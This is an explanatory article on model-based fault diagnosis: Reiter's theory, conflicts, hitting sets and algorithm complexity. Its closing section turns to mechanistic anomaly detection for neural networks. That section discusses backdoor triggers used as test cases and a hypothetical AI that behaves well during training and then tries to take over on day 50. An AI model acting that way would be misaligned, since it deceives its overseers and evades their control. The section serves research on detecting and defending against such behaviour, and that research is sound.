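# Consistency-based diagnosis and mechanistic anomaly detection

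## Describing a device and assuming its parts work

Consistency-based diagnosis is a method from artificial intelligence for finding the broken parts of a device. It uses a description of the device's design, including how each part behaves when it works, and assumes at first that every part works. If measurements contradict that assumption, it must be dropped for at least one part, and the method determines which parts could be at fault. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, formalized the idea in logic. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, independently developed an equivalent notion of a diagnosis and built a working program based on it.

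Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, flags an input to a neural network when the usual explanation of the network's behavior does not account for what the network does on that input. Like consistency-based diagnosis, it starts with an account of normal operation and looks for cases that do not fit. Consistency-based diagnosis, the older method, is easier to analyze because its standard example has only five components.

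### Three multipliers and two adders

The example is a circuit that multiplies and adds whole numbers. It has five inputs (A to E), two outputs (F and G), and three internal points (X, Y and Z) that carry values from the multipliers to the adders.

| Component | Computes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (multiplier) | X = A × C | 6 |
| M2 (multiplier) | Y = B × D | 6 |
| M3 (multiplier) | Z = C × E | 6 |
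| A1 (adder) | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 (adder) | G = Y + Z | 12 |

The expected values are for the inputs A=3, B=2, C=2, D=3 and E=3. Someone sets those inputs and measures outputs of F=10 and G=12. The problem is to work out which parts are broken.

A1 is an obvious suspect, since it should have added 6 and 6 to get 12, but F reads 10. M1 is another, because if it put out 4 instead of 6, a working A1 would give 10. M2 also feeds A1, but it cannot be the only broken part because it feeds A2 as well. If its output Y had dropped to 4, G would have dropped to 10, and G is still 12. M2 could still be one of two broken parts. If M2 put out 4 and M3 put out 8, then F would be 6 + 4 = 10 and G would be 4 + 8 = 12, as measured.

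### Diagnosis from the design and diagnosis from experience

The reasoning so far used the circuit's layout and some arithmetic, but no record of which chips tend to fail. Reiter contrasts this with diagnosis from experience and gives the example of MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford University program that advised physicians on bacterial infections and the choice of antibiotics. Medical experts supplied its knowledge as if-then rules. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reproduces one that applies when an organism's identity is uncertain and the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live in the presence of oxygen. The rule assigns a strength of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The original program had 200 such rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500.

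Rules of this kind suit medicine because few medical problems have algorithmic solutions that are both practical and valid, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. Physicians therefore have to reason with judgmental rules and empirical associations as well as with physiology. But such rules can fail when a device's design changes. Struss (2008), in *Model-based Problem Solving*, gives the example of a car that won't start. A mechanic might use the rule that if the lights are on, the battery is not flat. This rule depends on an unstated assumption that the car has one battery. It fails for a car with two, where one may supply the lights and the other the starter. The rules also depend on experience, which may not exist yet, as with a new model of car, or may be something nobody wants to gain, as with failures in nuclear power plants.

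Davis (1983), in *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning*, describes the alternative as the skill of an engineer who can troubleshoot a machine from its schematics without having seen it before. This approach treats anything that doesn't match the expected behavior as a fault, so the engineer needs no catalog of past failures, but someone must have an accurate description of the machine. De Kleer and Williams point out that engineering, unlike medicine, has very accurate models of its systems. Reiter does not deny that expert experience matters.

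Several programs worked from designs before 1987. *Local Methods for Localizing Faults in Electronic Circuits* (de Kleer, 1976) describes a program that started from a measured value and used the voltage-current properties of individual components to calculate values elsewhere in the circuit. When two calculations gave values for the same point, which de Kleer called a coincidence, comparing the values gave information about the components that the calculations had relied on. Because components have tolerances and meters have errors, the program had to propagate ranges of numbers, which made the comparison much more complicated.

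Randall Davis, at MIT, introduced constraint suspension in *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior* (1984). A working adder imposes a constraint on the values at its terminals. To test whether the adder could be faulty, the program drops that constraint, keeps the constraints of all the other components, and checks whether the measurements still lead to a contradiction. Hamscher and Davis (1987) apply the technique to the multiplier-adder circuit in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*. Dropping A1's constraint leaves no contradiction, and the calculation shows that if A1 is the faulty part, it is adding 6 and 6 to get 10. Dropping M1's constraint also leaves no contradiction, with M1 multiplying 3 by 2 to get 4.

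Michael Genesereth's 1984 program DART expressed the circuit as logical sentences and used a theorem prover to deduce which components were suspect and which tests would distinguish them. Reiter names de Kleer and Genesereth as the main influences on his theory. The field still lacked a general treatment of several simultaneous faults. Earlier programs had concentrated on cases where one broken component explains every symptom, and the obvious extension of Davis's method took time exponential in the number of potential faults.

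### The system description, the components and the observations

Reiter's theory has three ingredients. The first is the *system description*, SD, a set of logical sentences that describe how the components are connected and how each behaves when it works normally. The second is COMPONENTS, a finite list of names, here {M1, M2, M3, A1, A2}. The third is OBS, the observations, also written as a set of logical sentences.

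For the multiplier-adder circuit, SD needs one behavioral rule for each type of component. Reiter's own worked example is a small circuit of logic gates. His rule for an AND gate carries over directly to multipliers and adders:

```
MULT(x) ∧ ¬AB(x) → out(x) = in1(x) × in2(x)
ADD(x)  ∧ ¬AB(x) → out(x) = in1(x) + in2(x)
```

The first line means that if x is a multiplier and x is not abnormal, then the output of x is the product of its two inputs. SD also lists each component's type, includes the laws of arithmetic, and gives the wiring as equations. For instance, out(M1) = in1(A1) means that the output of M1 is the first input of A1. OBS consists of seven equations, five for the inputs and two for the readings, out(A1) = 10 and out(A2) = 12. The expected reading of 12 at F follows from SD and the inputs if we assume every component is normal, so it is not listed in either set.

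The way SD is written limits what a diagnosis can find. The wiring equations above hold unconditionally, so no diagnosis can include a broken wire. Allowing for broken wires would mean adding the wires to COMPONENTS and giving each a rule containing ¬AB. The theory permits this because "component" is a very general notion, which de Kleer and Williams extend to processes and even to steps in a logical inference. But COMPONENTS has to be complete before diagnosis begins. Troubleshooting also presumes that the description is correct and the device is faulty. De Kleer and Williams note that a scientist forming a theory presumes the opposite and treats every mismatch as a reason to change the model.

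### The abnormality predicate

Reiter borrowed the predicate AB, short for "abnormal", from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy wanted to write down common-sense facts in a form that many different programs could use, but most such facts have exceptions. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), he handles exceptions with rules that apply to anything not abnormal. For example, a bird flies unless it is abnormal in a certain respect, and ostriches and penguins are abnormal in that respect. A procedure called circumscription then makes the set of abnormal things as small as the stated facts allow. If we are told that Tweety is a canary and Joe is an ostrich, we can then conclude that Tweety can fly and Joe cannot.

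This reasoning is *nonmonotonic*, meaning that a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. For example, someone who knows only that Joe is a bird should conclude that Joe flies, but should drop that conclusion on learning that Joe is an ostrich. Similarly, in device diagnosis, each component c has an *abnormality assumption*, ¬AB(c), which is held by default and dropped only if the observations contradict it. McCarthy's list of reasonable conjectures includes a very similar one, that a tool known to be present can be used for its normal function.

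McCarthy attached abnormality to aspects of a thing. He argued that every object is abnormal in some way, and that a bird that can't fly should still count as normal in having feathers. Reiter's basic rules are coarser, because AB(A1) applies to the adder as a whole. If it holds, nothing about A1 follows from the rule for adders. But Reiter allows several AB predicates where finer distinctions matter.

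The rules describe only how normal components behave. A normal M1 outputs the product of its inputs, but an abnormal M1 could output 4, 5,000, or even the correct value, 6, since a broken part can still give the right answer on some inputs. A description like this, which leaves faulty behavior entirely open, is a *weak fault model*. De Kleer and Williams consider it an important advantage that the user has to supply only correct models of the components. A *strong fault model* also describes the ways in which a part can fail.

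### What counts as a diagnosis

By definition, the device is faulty if the sentences in SD and OBS, together with ¬AB(c) for every component c, are inconsistent, meaning that they cannot all be true at once. In the example, they are inconsistent because they imply both F=12 and F=10.

A *diagnosis* assigns the blame. It is a set of components, usually written Δ, such that the following collection of sentences is consistent:

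SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c in COMPONENTS but not in Δ}

A set of components Δ passes the test if the measurements no longer contradict the description when we assume that the components in Δ are abnormal and all the others are normal. {A1} passes. With the other four parts normal, X, Y and Z are all 6 and G is 12, as observed, while F can take any value because no rule constrains A1. {M2} fails for the reason given earlier, but {M2, M3} passes.

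The diagnosis that everything is broken, {M1, M2, M3, A1, A2}, is also consistent with the observations. Under a weak fault model, each behavioral rule has "not abnormal" among its conditions, so when every component is abnormal, no rule applies. Only the wiring, the arithmetic and the readings remain, and these don't conflict. They wouldn't conflict if F had read 0 or 1,000 either. Only an observation that contradicts the unconditional part of SD, such as different values at the two ends of one wire, would rule this diagnosis out. Because it fits almost any reading, it gives a repairer no information about where to look.

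The same problem occurs in less extreme cases. If {A1} is a diagnosis, then so is every set that includes A1, such as {A1, M3}, because calling another part abnormal only removes constraints. Of the 32 possible sets of components in this circuit, 27 are consistent with the readings.

Reiter therefore adds a *principle of parsimony*, under which a diagnosis should conjecture that "some minimal set of components are faulty". A set is minimal if treating any one of its components as normal again would bring back the contradiction. Reiter uses the word "diagnosis" only for minimal sets. In the broader usage, any consistent set is a diagnosis, and the minimal ones are called *minimal diagnoses*. Only four of the 27 consistent sets are minimal.

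Reiter also proves that in a minimal diagnosis, it follows logically that each component is broken, given the description, the observations and the assumption that all components outside the diagnosis work. If M1, M2, M3 and A2 work, then A1 must be broken, because it received 6 and 6 and output 10. The set {A1, M3} doesn't meet this condition, because the readings don't imply that M3 is broken once A1 is.

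A minimal diagnosis need not be the smallest one. {M2, M3} is minimal even though {A1} has fewer members, because neither M2 alone nor M3 alone would account for the readings. James Reggia and colleagues, in a theory of medical diagnosis from the same period, at first kept only the explanations with the fewest disorders. Reiter objected that in his logic-gate example this rule would keep a single fault and miss two plausible double faults, and Reggia's group independently reached the same view. Parsimony in Reiter's sense does not imply that single faults are more likely than double ones. It also doesn't provide a way to find the minimal diagnoses without testing every set, which would be infeasible for a device with hundreds of parts.

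### Weights, activations and reasons

A trained neural network is also a device that turns inputs into outputs. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Its design and a large set of internal numbers, the *weights*, determine which function it computes. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones, and after that the weights stay fixed. The network computes in layers, each of which uses its weights to combine the numbers from the layer before. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. Anyone who has the network can read all of its activations for any input, as if each wire in the circuit had a meter on it, but nobody has a ready-made system description of what each activation is for.

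A device can produce the same correct output in different ways. In the circuit, G reads 12 if M2 and M3 both output 6, or if M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8. Similarly, a network might label most photographs of cows correctly because of the animal's shape, but label one correctly only because of the pasture in the background. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to tell such cases apart by checking whether the output on a particular input arose for the usual reason.

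## From contradictions to minimal diagnoses

A program could find a device's minimal diagnoses by testing every set of components, but a device with 100 components has about 10^30 sets. The methods of Reiter and of de Kleer and Williams avoid most of this work by starting from the contradictions. Each contradiction comes from assuming that every component in a particular group works, and these groups determine the minimal diagnoses.

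### Two conflicts in the circuit

A *conflict* is a set of components that cannot all be working normally, given the description and the observations. If M1 and M2 work, then X and Y are both 6, and if A1 works too, F should be 12. The observed value is 10, so at least one of the three is broken, and {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict.

Adding M3 to this set would give another conflict, because assuming that the original three components all work would still contradict the reading. The larger set would be less informative, though, since M3 played no part in the calculation. A conflict is *minimal* if no proper subset of it is a conflict. Every conflict contains a minimal one, so a program only needs to track the minimal ones.

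The reading G=12 is what a working circuit would show, but it still produces a conflict, because there are two ways to predict G. The obvious way starts from the inputs. M2 and M3 each output 6, A2 adds them to get 12, and the reading agrees. The other way starts from the reading at F and makes no assumption about M2:

1. If M1 works, X is 6.
2. If A1 works, Y must be 4, because X + Y is 10.
3. If M3 works, Z is 6.
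4. If A2 works, G is 4 + 6 = 10.

The reading is 12, so these four components cannot all be working, which makes {A1, A2, M1, M3} a conflict. The second step infers one of the adder's inputs from its output and its other input. This works because the adder's rule is an equation linking three values, and any two of them determine the third, even though a real adder can't run backward.

G=12 matches the obvious prediction, but this doesn't show that M2, M3 and A2 work. As de Kleer and Williams note, an inverter with its output stuck at 1 still gives the right answer whenever its input is 0.

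### Diagnoses as hitting sets

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. Each conflict contains at least one broken component, so the broken components must form a hitting set for the conflicts.

The circuit has two minimal conflicts, {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, A2, M1, M3}. A1 and M1 each belong to both, so {A1} and {M1} are hitting sets. A hitting set that contains neither A1 nor M1 must include M2 to hit the first conflict and either A2 or M3 to hit the second. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {A1}, {M1}, {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}, and these are the circuit's four minimal diagnoses.

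Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are always exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. The proof uses an equivalent definition of a minimal diagnosis. A set of components Δ is a minimal diagnosis exactly when the remaining components are not a conflict but become one if we add any member of Δ. For {M2, M3}, the remaining components are {A1, A2, M1}, which is not a conflict, but adding either M2 or M3 makes it one.

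Suppose Δ is a minimal diagnosis. Then Δ hits every conflict. If it missed one, that conflict would lie entirely within the components outside Δ, so those components would also form a conflict, which is impossible because Δ is a diagnosis. Δ is also a minimal hitting set. For each component c in Δ, the components outside Δ together with c form a conflict, because Δ is a minimal diagnosis. Since c is the only member of Δ in that conflict, Δ would miss it without c.

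Suppose that Δ is a minimal hitting set. Δ hits every conflict, and the rest contains no member of Δ, so the rest can't be a conflict. Each c in Δ must be the only member of Δ in some conflict, because otherwise Δ would still hit every conflict without c. That conflict lies within the rest plus c, so the rest plus c is also a conflict. Δ therefore meets both conditions for a minimal diagnosis.

A single component can therefore explain all the readings only if it belongs to every conflict. Davis's earlier procedure for single faults used this idea by intersecting the conflicts it had found. It then suspended each remaining suspect's constraint to check for further contradictions. Reiter's theory formally justifies this procedure.

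### Growing a hitting-set tree

To use the theorem, we first have to find the conflicts. Finding one means proving a contradiction, which can be slow, so Reiter's algorithm is designed to find as few as possible. It uses a theorem prover that takes a set of components, assumes they all work, and returns a conflict among them if one exists.

The algorithm organizes its search as a tree. Each branch stands for a component presumed broken, and the path from the root to a node lists all the components presumed broken at that node. For the multiplier-adder circuit, the tree can look like this:

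```
{A1, M1, M2}
├─ A1: no conflict left, so {A1} is a diagnosis
├─ M1: no conflict left, so {M1} is a diagnosis
└─ M2: {A1, A2, M1, M3}
    ├─ A1: closed
    ├─ M1: closed
    ├─ A2: no conflict left, so {M2, A2} is a diagnosis
    └─ M3: no conflict left, so {M2, M3} is a diagnosis
```

At the root, the prover assumes that all five components work and returns {A1, M1, M2}. At least one of these must be broken, so the root gets a branch for each. On the A1 branch, the prover assumes that the other four components work and finds no contradiction, which makes {A1} a diagnosis. The same happens with M1. On the M2 branch, the other four components are still in conflict, so that node gets four branches. The algorithm closes two of them without calling the prover, because {M2, A1} and {M2, M1} contain diagnoses it has already found and so can't be minimal. The search takes six calls to the prover.

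The algorithm builds the tree breadth-first, finishing each level before it starts the next. It therefore finds diagnoses in order of size, and someone who thinks three simultaneous faults are too unlikely to consider can stop after the second level.

The algorithm also reuses labels. Suppose the conflicts are {a, b} and {c, d}, and the root has the label {a, b}. On the branch for a, the prover returns {c, d}. The branch for b needs a conflict that doesn't contain b, so the algorithm copies {c, d} instead of calling the prover again. When two nodes have the same components on their paths, in any order, the algorithm keeps only one of them.

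Another pruning rule handles provers that return conflicts larger than necessary. Suppose the prover had first returned {A1, A2, M1, M2} for the circuit. The root would then have an extra branch for A2, and on that branch the prover would find the smaller conflict {A1, M1, M2}. The root's label therefore didn't need A2, so the algorithm cuts the A2 branch and everything below it. It still finds the diagnosis {M2, A2} through the M2 branch.

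### The error in the pruning rules

The rule for cutting branches can interact badly with the rules for closing nodes. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, show this with the conflicts {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}. Every hitting set needs b because of the conflict {b}, and it needs a or c because of {a, c}. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {a, b} and {b, c}. Reiter's algorithm can grow this tree:

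```
{a, b}
├─ a: {b, c}
│   ├─ b: hitting set {a, b}
│   └─ c: {b, d}
│       ├─ b: closed
│       └─ d: {b}
└─ b: {a, c}
    ├─ a: closed, because {a, b} is already in the tree
    └─ c: hitting set {b, c}
```

The algorithm labels the node at the end of the path a, c, d last, and the prover returns {b} there. Since {b} is a proper subset of the root's label {a, b}, the algorithm cuts the root's branch for a, which removes the node that recorded the diagnosis {a, b}. The algorithm had already closed the other path to that diagnosis, through b and then a, as a duplicate. Only {b, c} remains, although {a, b} is also a correct diagnosis.

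Greiner and colleagues replace the tree with a directed acyclic graph, in which a node can have several parents. When the path through b and then a reaches the set {a, b}, the new algorithm connects the path to the existing node instead of closing it. Cutting the root's branch for a then removes only one of that node's two parents, so the node stays.

They also make explicit a step that Reiter described in his text but left out of his algorithm. After a cut, the node above it must take the smaller conflict as its new label. Otherwise, with the conflicts {a, b}, {a} and {b}, the algorithm would cut both branches at the root and find no diagnoses. Both errors can arise only if the prover returns conflicts that aren't minimal.

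### Recording the assumptions behind each value

The General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), the program that de Kleer and Williams built, obtains its conflicts as a by-product of calculating values. For each value that it predicts, it records which components it had to assume were working. Such a set of assumptions is called an *environment*. After the readings at F and G, the program has these records for the circuit's internal points:

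| Point | Predicted value | Smallest environments that support it |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | {M1} |
| X | 4 | {A1, M2} or {A1, A2, M3} |
| Y | 6 | {M2} or {A2, M3} |
| Y | 4 | {A1, M1} |
| Z | 6 | {M3} or {A2, M2} |
| Z | 8 | {A1, A2, M1} |

Y=6 has two environments because there are two ways to derive it. If M2 works, it multiplies 2 by 3 to give 6. If M3 and A2 work, M3 outputs 6, so Y must also be 6 for A2 to output the 12 at G. Y can't be both 6 and 4, so combining either environment for Y=6 with the one for Y=4 gives a conflict. Combining {M2} with {A1, M1} gives {A1, M1, M2}, and combining {A2, M3} with {A1, M1} gives {A1, A2, M1, M3}.

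GDE records its inferences in an *assumption-based truth maintenance system*, which de Kleer had published in 1986. The system stores each inference with the values it depends on, so GDE never repeats one. If a new measurement adds an environment to a value, the system updates everything derived from that value. GDE carries out the inferences with the smallest environments first and stops working in any environment that turns out to be contradictory, so it produces only minimal conflicts.

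GDE then updates its diagnoses one conflict at a time. Before any conflict appears, the only minimal diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that everything works. After the conflict {A1, M1, M2}, GDE replaces the empty set with {A1}, {M1} and {M2}. After the conflict {A1, A2, M1, M3}, {A1} and {M1} remain diagnoses but {M2} does not, so GDE extends {M2} with each member of the conflict. It discards {M2, A1} and {M2, M1} because each contains a smaller diagnosis, and keeps {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}.

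The number of environments could still grow exponentially. De Kleer and Williams rely on the fact that most components in a real circuit interact with only a few others, so most combinations of assumptions yield no new predictions. Their method also still works if the inference procedure misses some consequences. It will then find fewer conflicts and keep some diagnoses that it should have eliminated, but it will never eliminate one wrongly.

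### A measurement that replaces every diagnosis

Suppose someone now measures Y, the output of M2. Y should be 6 if A1 or M1 is the only broken part, and 4 if the broken parts are M2 and either A2 or M3. In Reiter's example, the measured value is 5.

None of the four diagnoses allows this. In GDE's records, every environment that supports a wrong prediction becomes a conflict, so the new minimal conflicts are {M2}, {A1, M1} and {A2, M3}. M2 must be broken, because it received 2 and 3 and output 5. At least one of A1 and M1 must be broken, because 6 + 5 is 11 and F reads 10. At least one of A2 and M3 must be broken, because 5 + 6 is 11 and G reads 12. The minimal diagnoses are now {M2, A1, A2}, {M2, A1, M3}, {M2, M1, A2} and {M2, M1, M3}.

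This reasoning is nonmonotonic because one new reading has overturned conclusions that the earlier readings supported. Before the measurement, every minimal diagnosis had at most two broken parts, and now each has three. The nonmonotonicity comes from the preference for minimal sets. The measurement adds no new sets of components that are consistent with the readings, and only reduces their number from 27 to 9. The four new minimal diagnoses were already among the 27, but each contained a smaller set that also fitted the earlier readings.

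Reiter proved that if every current diagnosis makes a prediction about a measurement, the diagnoses that predicted the result survive, the others fail, and any new diagnosis is a proper superset of one that failed. If the device was already known to be faulty, every new diagnosis therefore involves more than one fault. For someone who is sure that only one part is broken, such measurements can rule out suspects but never add any. For example, if X reads 6, then A1 is the only remaining single fault.

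### Diagnoses as extensions of a default theory

Reiter had already developed *default logic*, a general system for reasoning with assumptions that hold unless something contradicts them. A default theory consists of a set of facts and a set of default rules. For diagnosis, the facts are SD and OBS, and each component c has one rule: if it is consistent to assume ¬AB(c), conclude ¬AB(c).

The rules can't all apply at once when the device is faulty. An *extension* is a set of beliefs reached by applying rules until no more can be applied without contradiction, then drawing every logical conclusion. The circuit has four extensions with the original readings. In one, M1, M2, M3 and A2 are normal, which implies that Y is 6 and A1 is abnormal. In another, A1, A2 and M1 are normal, which implies that Y is 4, Z is 8, and M2 and M3 are abnormal.

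Reiter proved that extensions and minimal diagnoses correspond one to one. Each extension contains exactly the sentences that follow from assuming that the components in its diagnosis are broken and all the others work. They correspond because a minimal diagnosis gives up as few as possible of the assumptions ¬AB(c) (that component c works normally), and so keeps as many as possible. David Poole and his colleagues independently noticed the connection and used a theorem prover for default logic to compute diagnoses.

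### How hard the computation is

Finding conflicts and finding hitting sets can both require a lot of computation. In first-order logic, the language Reiter uses for most of his paper, no procedure can decide in every case whether a set of sentences is consistent. Consistency is decidable for many practical systems, including digital circuits and systems of linear equations. But even in propositional logic, which has only true-or-false statements and connectives such as "and" and "not", checking consistency is NP-complete. No known algorithm for an NP-complete problem is fast on all inputs.

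Rodler (2022) notes in *How should I compute my candidates?* that even if each consistency check is fast, no algorithm can compute two or more minimal diagnoses in polynomial time for every device unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, since it would mean that every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

Even with a complete list of the minimal conflicts, finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, and listing all the minimal hitting sets can take a long time because there can be so many. For example, thirty conflicts of two components each, with no component in common, have 2^30 minimal hitting sets, or about a billion. Researchers therefore compare the running time with N, the combined size of the input and the output. An algorithm is *output-polynomial* if its running time is at most some fixed power of N.

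Whether such an algorithm exists had been an open question since 1987. The best known method, by Fredman and Khachiyan, takes time N^O(log N / log log N), which grows slightly faster than any fixed power of N. In October 2026, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa proved in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* that no output-polynomial algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely used assumption implies that every algorithm for 3SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true.

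Their proof converts a 3SAT formula into a collection of sets and a list of some of its minimal hitting sets. The list is complete exactly when no assignment of truth values makes the formula true. The conversion is efficient enough that a polynomial-time test for completeness would solve 3SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

In practice, the fastest program for this task is Minimal-to-Maximal Conversion Search (MMCS), which Murakami and Uno published in 2014. It builds up a partial hitting set and abandons it as soon as some member becomes redundant. In *Minimal-to-Maximal Conversion Search Is Not Output-Polynomial*, Hörmann and Schirneck (2026) constructed inputs that have few solutions but on which MMCS takes exponential time. They also made MMCS significantly faster on practical data by having it first try the candidates that belong to the fewest sets.

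These results concern complete lists, which a repairer seldom needs. Many diagnostic programs stop after the smallest few diagnoses or the most probable ones, and some give up other guarantees to save time or memory. Rodler compares more than 30 algorithms on 12 features, and four of them illustrate the main choices:

| Algorithm | Conflicts | Order of diagnoses | Memory in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
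| GDE (1987) | Computed in advance | By size or probability | Exponential |
| Reiter's tree (1987) | Computed when needed | By size | Exponential |
| Inv-HS-Tree (2014) | Not used | No fixed order | Polynomial |
| RBF-HS (2022) | Computed when needed | By size or probability | Polynomial |

All four can find every minimal diagnosis, given enough time and memory. Inv-HS-Tree searches for diagnoses directly, without using conflicts. It can do this because a set of components is a diagnosis exactly when the remaining components are not a conflict. Rodler recommends such direct methods where proving contradictions takes a lot of computation. Conflicts are useful for systematic search, and every algorithm in the comparison that can output diagnoses in any chosen order of preference relies on them.

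### Other provers and other kinds of system

Reiter's algorithm needs only conflicts from the prover, so other programs can replace the prover. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) diagnoses C programs and Boolean circuits using a satisfiability solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. Its algorithm computes a smallest hitting set for the conflicts found so far and checks it against each observation separately. If the set fails for any observation, the solver returns a new conflict and the algorithm repeats these steps. *Trust a Few* (2026), which looks for the weakest assumptions that make a security protocol safe, gets its conflicts from a protocol verifier.

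*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) applies the idea to sets of contradictory claims in ordinary language. Its program narrows each inconsistency to a small group of claims, then deletes a hitting set for the groups it has found. It chooses the deletions with a fast greedy method, so it may remove more claims than necessary. The result also depends on the judge that decides whether claims are consistent, since ordinary language has no equivalent of a sound and complete theorem prover.

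Systems whose faults happen over time require a larger change, because Reiter's diagnoses are sets, which can't show that a fault occurred twice or that one fault came before another. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) gives an example from a database of employment records. One worker's record shows a job starting, ending, having its terms changed, and then ending again. At least one entry must be wrong, and a diagnosis is a list of corrections that may include the same type several times. In a power grid, the order of events matters too, because a circuit breaker opening can explain a later voltage drop but not an earlier one.

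Grastien and colleagues therefore replace sets of components with hypotheses of any form and add a rule for which are preferable. A diagnosis is a most-preferred hypothesis among those consistent with the model and the observations. A conflict becomes a set of hypotheses that the observations rule out together, so the search can skip all of them after one test.

There may now be infinitely many hypotheses, so a simple search may never end. If the right answer is that fault 1 occurred once, the program could keep testing forever whether fault 2 occurred once, twice, three times and so on. Grastien and colleagues prevent this by skipping any hypothesis that could lead only to diagnoses already covered by others. They prove that the search then ends whenever each hypothesis is a finite number of steps from the most preferred one. In tests on alarm processing in power systems and on checking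 records of business processes, a version built on a satisfiability solver solved most of the problems, including some that earlier methods could not solve.

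## How mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input

In the multiplier-adder circuit, a wrong reading at F showed that something was broken. Mechanistic anomaly detection is for harder cases, where the output looks right but may have been produced in the wrong way. Christiano introduced the method with a thought experiment about a vault in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a network to report information that it uses internally but that people can't read off its outputs.

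### A diamond in a vault

A vault contains a diamond and several cameras. A network predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner wants to use its predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But the cameras could show a diamond because it is still there, because a robber has replaced it with a fake, or because someone has tampered with the cameras. An accurate network predicts the same images in all three cases, so the owner can't tell from the predictions alone which plans to trust.

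The owner has some trusted data, situations in which the diamond appeared to be safe because it really was. On these inputs, the network predicts millions of pixels that form the image of a diamond. The predicted views from cameras at different angles show it in the same place, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. This pattern is too specific to be a coincidence, so something must explain it.

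One explanation of the pattern is that training pushed the network toward accurate predictions, and real diamonds stay where they are. Christiano wants an explanation that doesn't mention training. Once training is over, the weights alone determine what the network does with an input, so it should be possible to explain the pattern from the weights and the kinds of input in the trusted data. Such an explanation is called the *normal explanation*, π.

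What π contains depends on the network. A simple network might treat the diamond as a basic object whose properties don't change. A more complex one might simulate light bouncing off atoms, in which case the image is stable because the arrangement of atoms is stable. Suppose the more complex network predicts the images for a robbery in which a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The images don't change, but π no longer applies, because π relies on the atoms staying in place and in the simulation they didn't. The images match only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance.

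π would fail even if the replica were correct down to the last atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, and a theft is a very large disturbance. Christiano suspects that if a thief takes the diamond, the images can't stay unchanged for the normal reason. The argument depends on the network representing the theft somewhere in its calculations. If the network arrived at the same images by the same steps whether or not a theft took place, the theft couldn't be detected from its activations.

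### Comparing an output with the normal explanation

The general procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a behavior to measure and express it as a function f, which gives a number for each input. In the vault, f could measure how strongly the network predicts that the diamond will appear safe.
2. Collect trusted data and calculate the average of f on it, written E[f]. The individual values will vary around this average.
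3. Find an explanation π of why f has this average and why it varies as it does.
4. For a new input x*, calculate the deviation f(x*) − E[f] and determine how much of it the mechanisms in π account for.

Suppose that f averages 2 on trusted data and usually lies between 1 and 3, and that π attributes the variation to the size of the object in a picture. A new picture gives f = 9, a deviation of 7 from the average. If the object is enormous and its size accounts for all 7, the output is high for a normal reason. If its size accounts for only 1, the remaining 6 has another cause.

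Christiano proposes testing the procedure on backdoors, because researchers can build in a second mechanism deliberately. They train a network to do a task on clean data and to output large numbers when the input contains a trigger. A detector then has to recognize which large outputs the trigger caused. This should be much easier than finding a hidden backdoor in a network without seeing an input that activates it.

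Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual things. Mark Xu, who worked on mechanistic anomaly detection with Christiano, explained the difference in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. A widget factory can measure each widget and reject any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. It doesn't need to know what a bad widget looks like, provided that most widgets are good and the bad ones differ on something it can measure. The vault's owner can't rely on this, because every camera image still looks normal after a successful theft. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore checks whether the network arrived at its output in the usual way.

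Each of the two methods can flag an input that the other does not. For example, if a network has learned to add, numbers larger than any in its training data are an outlier. But if the network adds them with the same algorithm as before, Xu would not want the detector to flag the input.

Filan raised a case of the opposite kind, in which a system checks every day whether it is before day 50, behaves well if it is, and otherwise tries to take over. Its training ends on day 40. Xu answered that the detector should flag the input on day 50, even though that day may look like any other and the system runs the same check as always. Any explanation of why the system behaved well in training would have to state that the check always came out true, and that explanation fails on day 50, when the check comes out false. But many harmless facts, such as the year, are also constant throughout training,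 and the detector might flag changes in those too.

### Dropping reasons up to a limit

So far, π has been a single explanation with no bad mechanisms in it. In practice, a network may produce the same behavior through many mechanisms, and the trusted data may include a few unnoticed cases of tampering. A complete explanation of the behavior would then include tampering as one reason diamonds appear safe. The owner can't just delete tampering from π, because π doesn't label mechanisms as good or bad.

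Christiano's solution relies on bad reasons being rare in carefully chosen data. The owner picks a small ε that is larger than the share of the behavior that bad reasons could account for, so the good reasons together must explain at least 1 − ε of the behavior on trusted data. A sub-explanation, which keeps some of the mechanisms in π and drops the others, is *plausibly good* if it also explains at least that much. Any plausibly good sub-explanation might be the true set of good reasons, so for a new input the rule finds the smallest share of the behavior that any of them accounts for, and flags the input if that share is too low.

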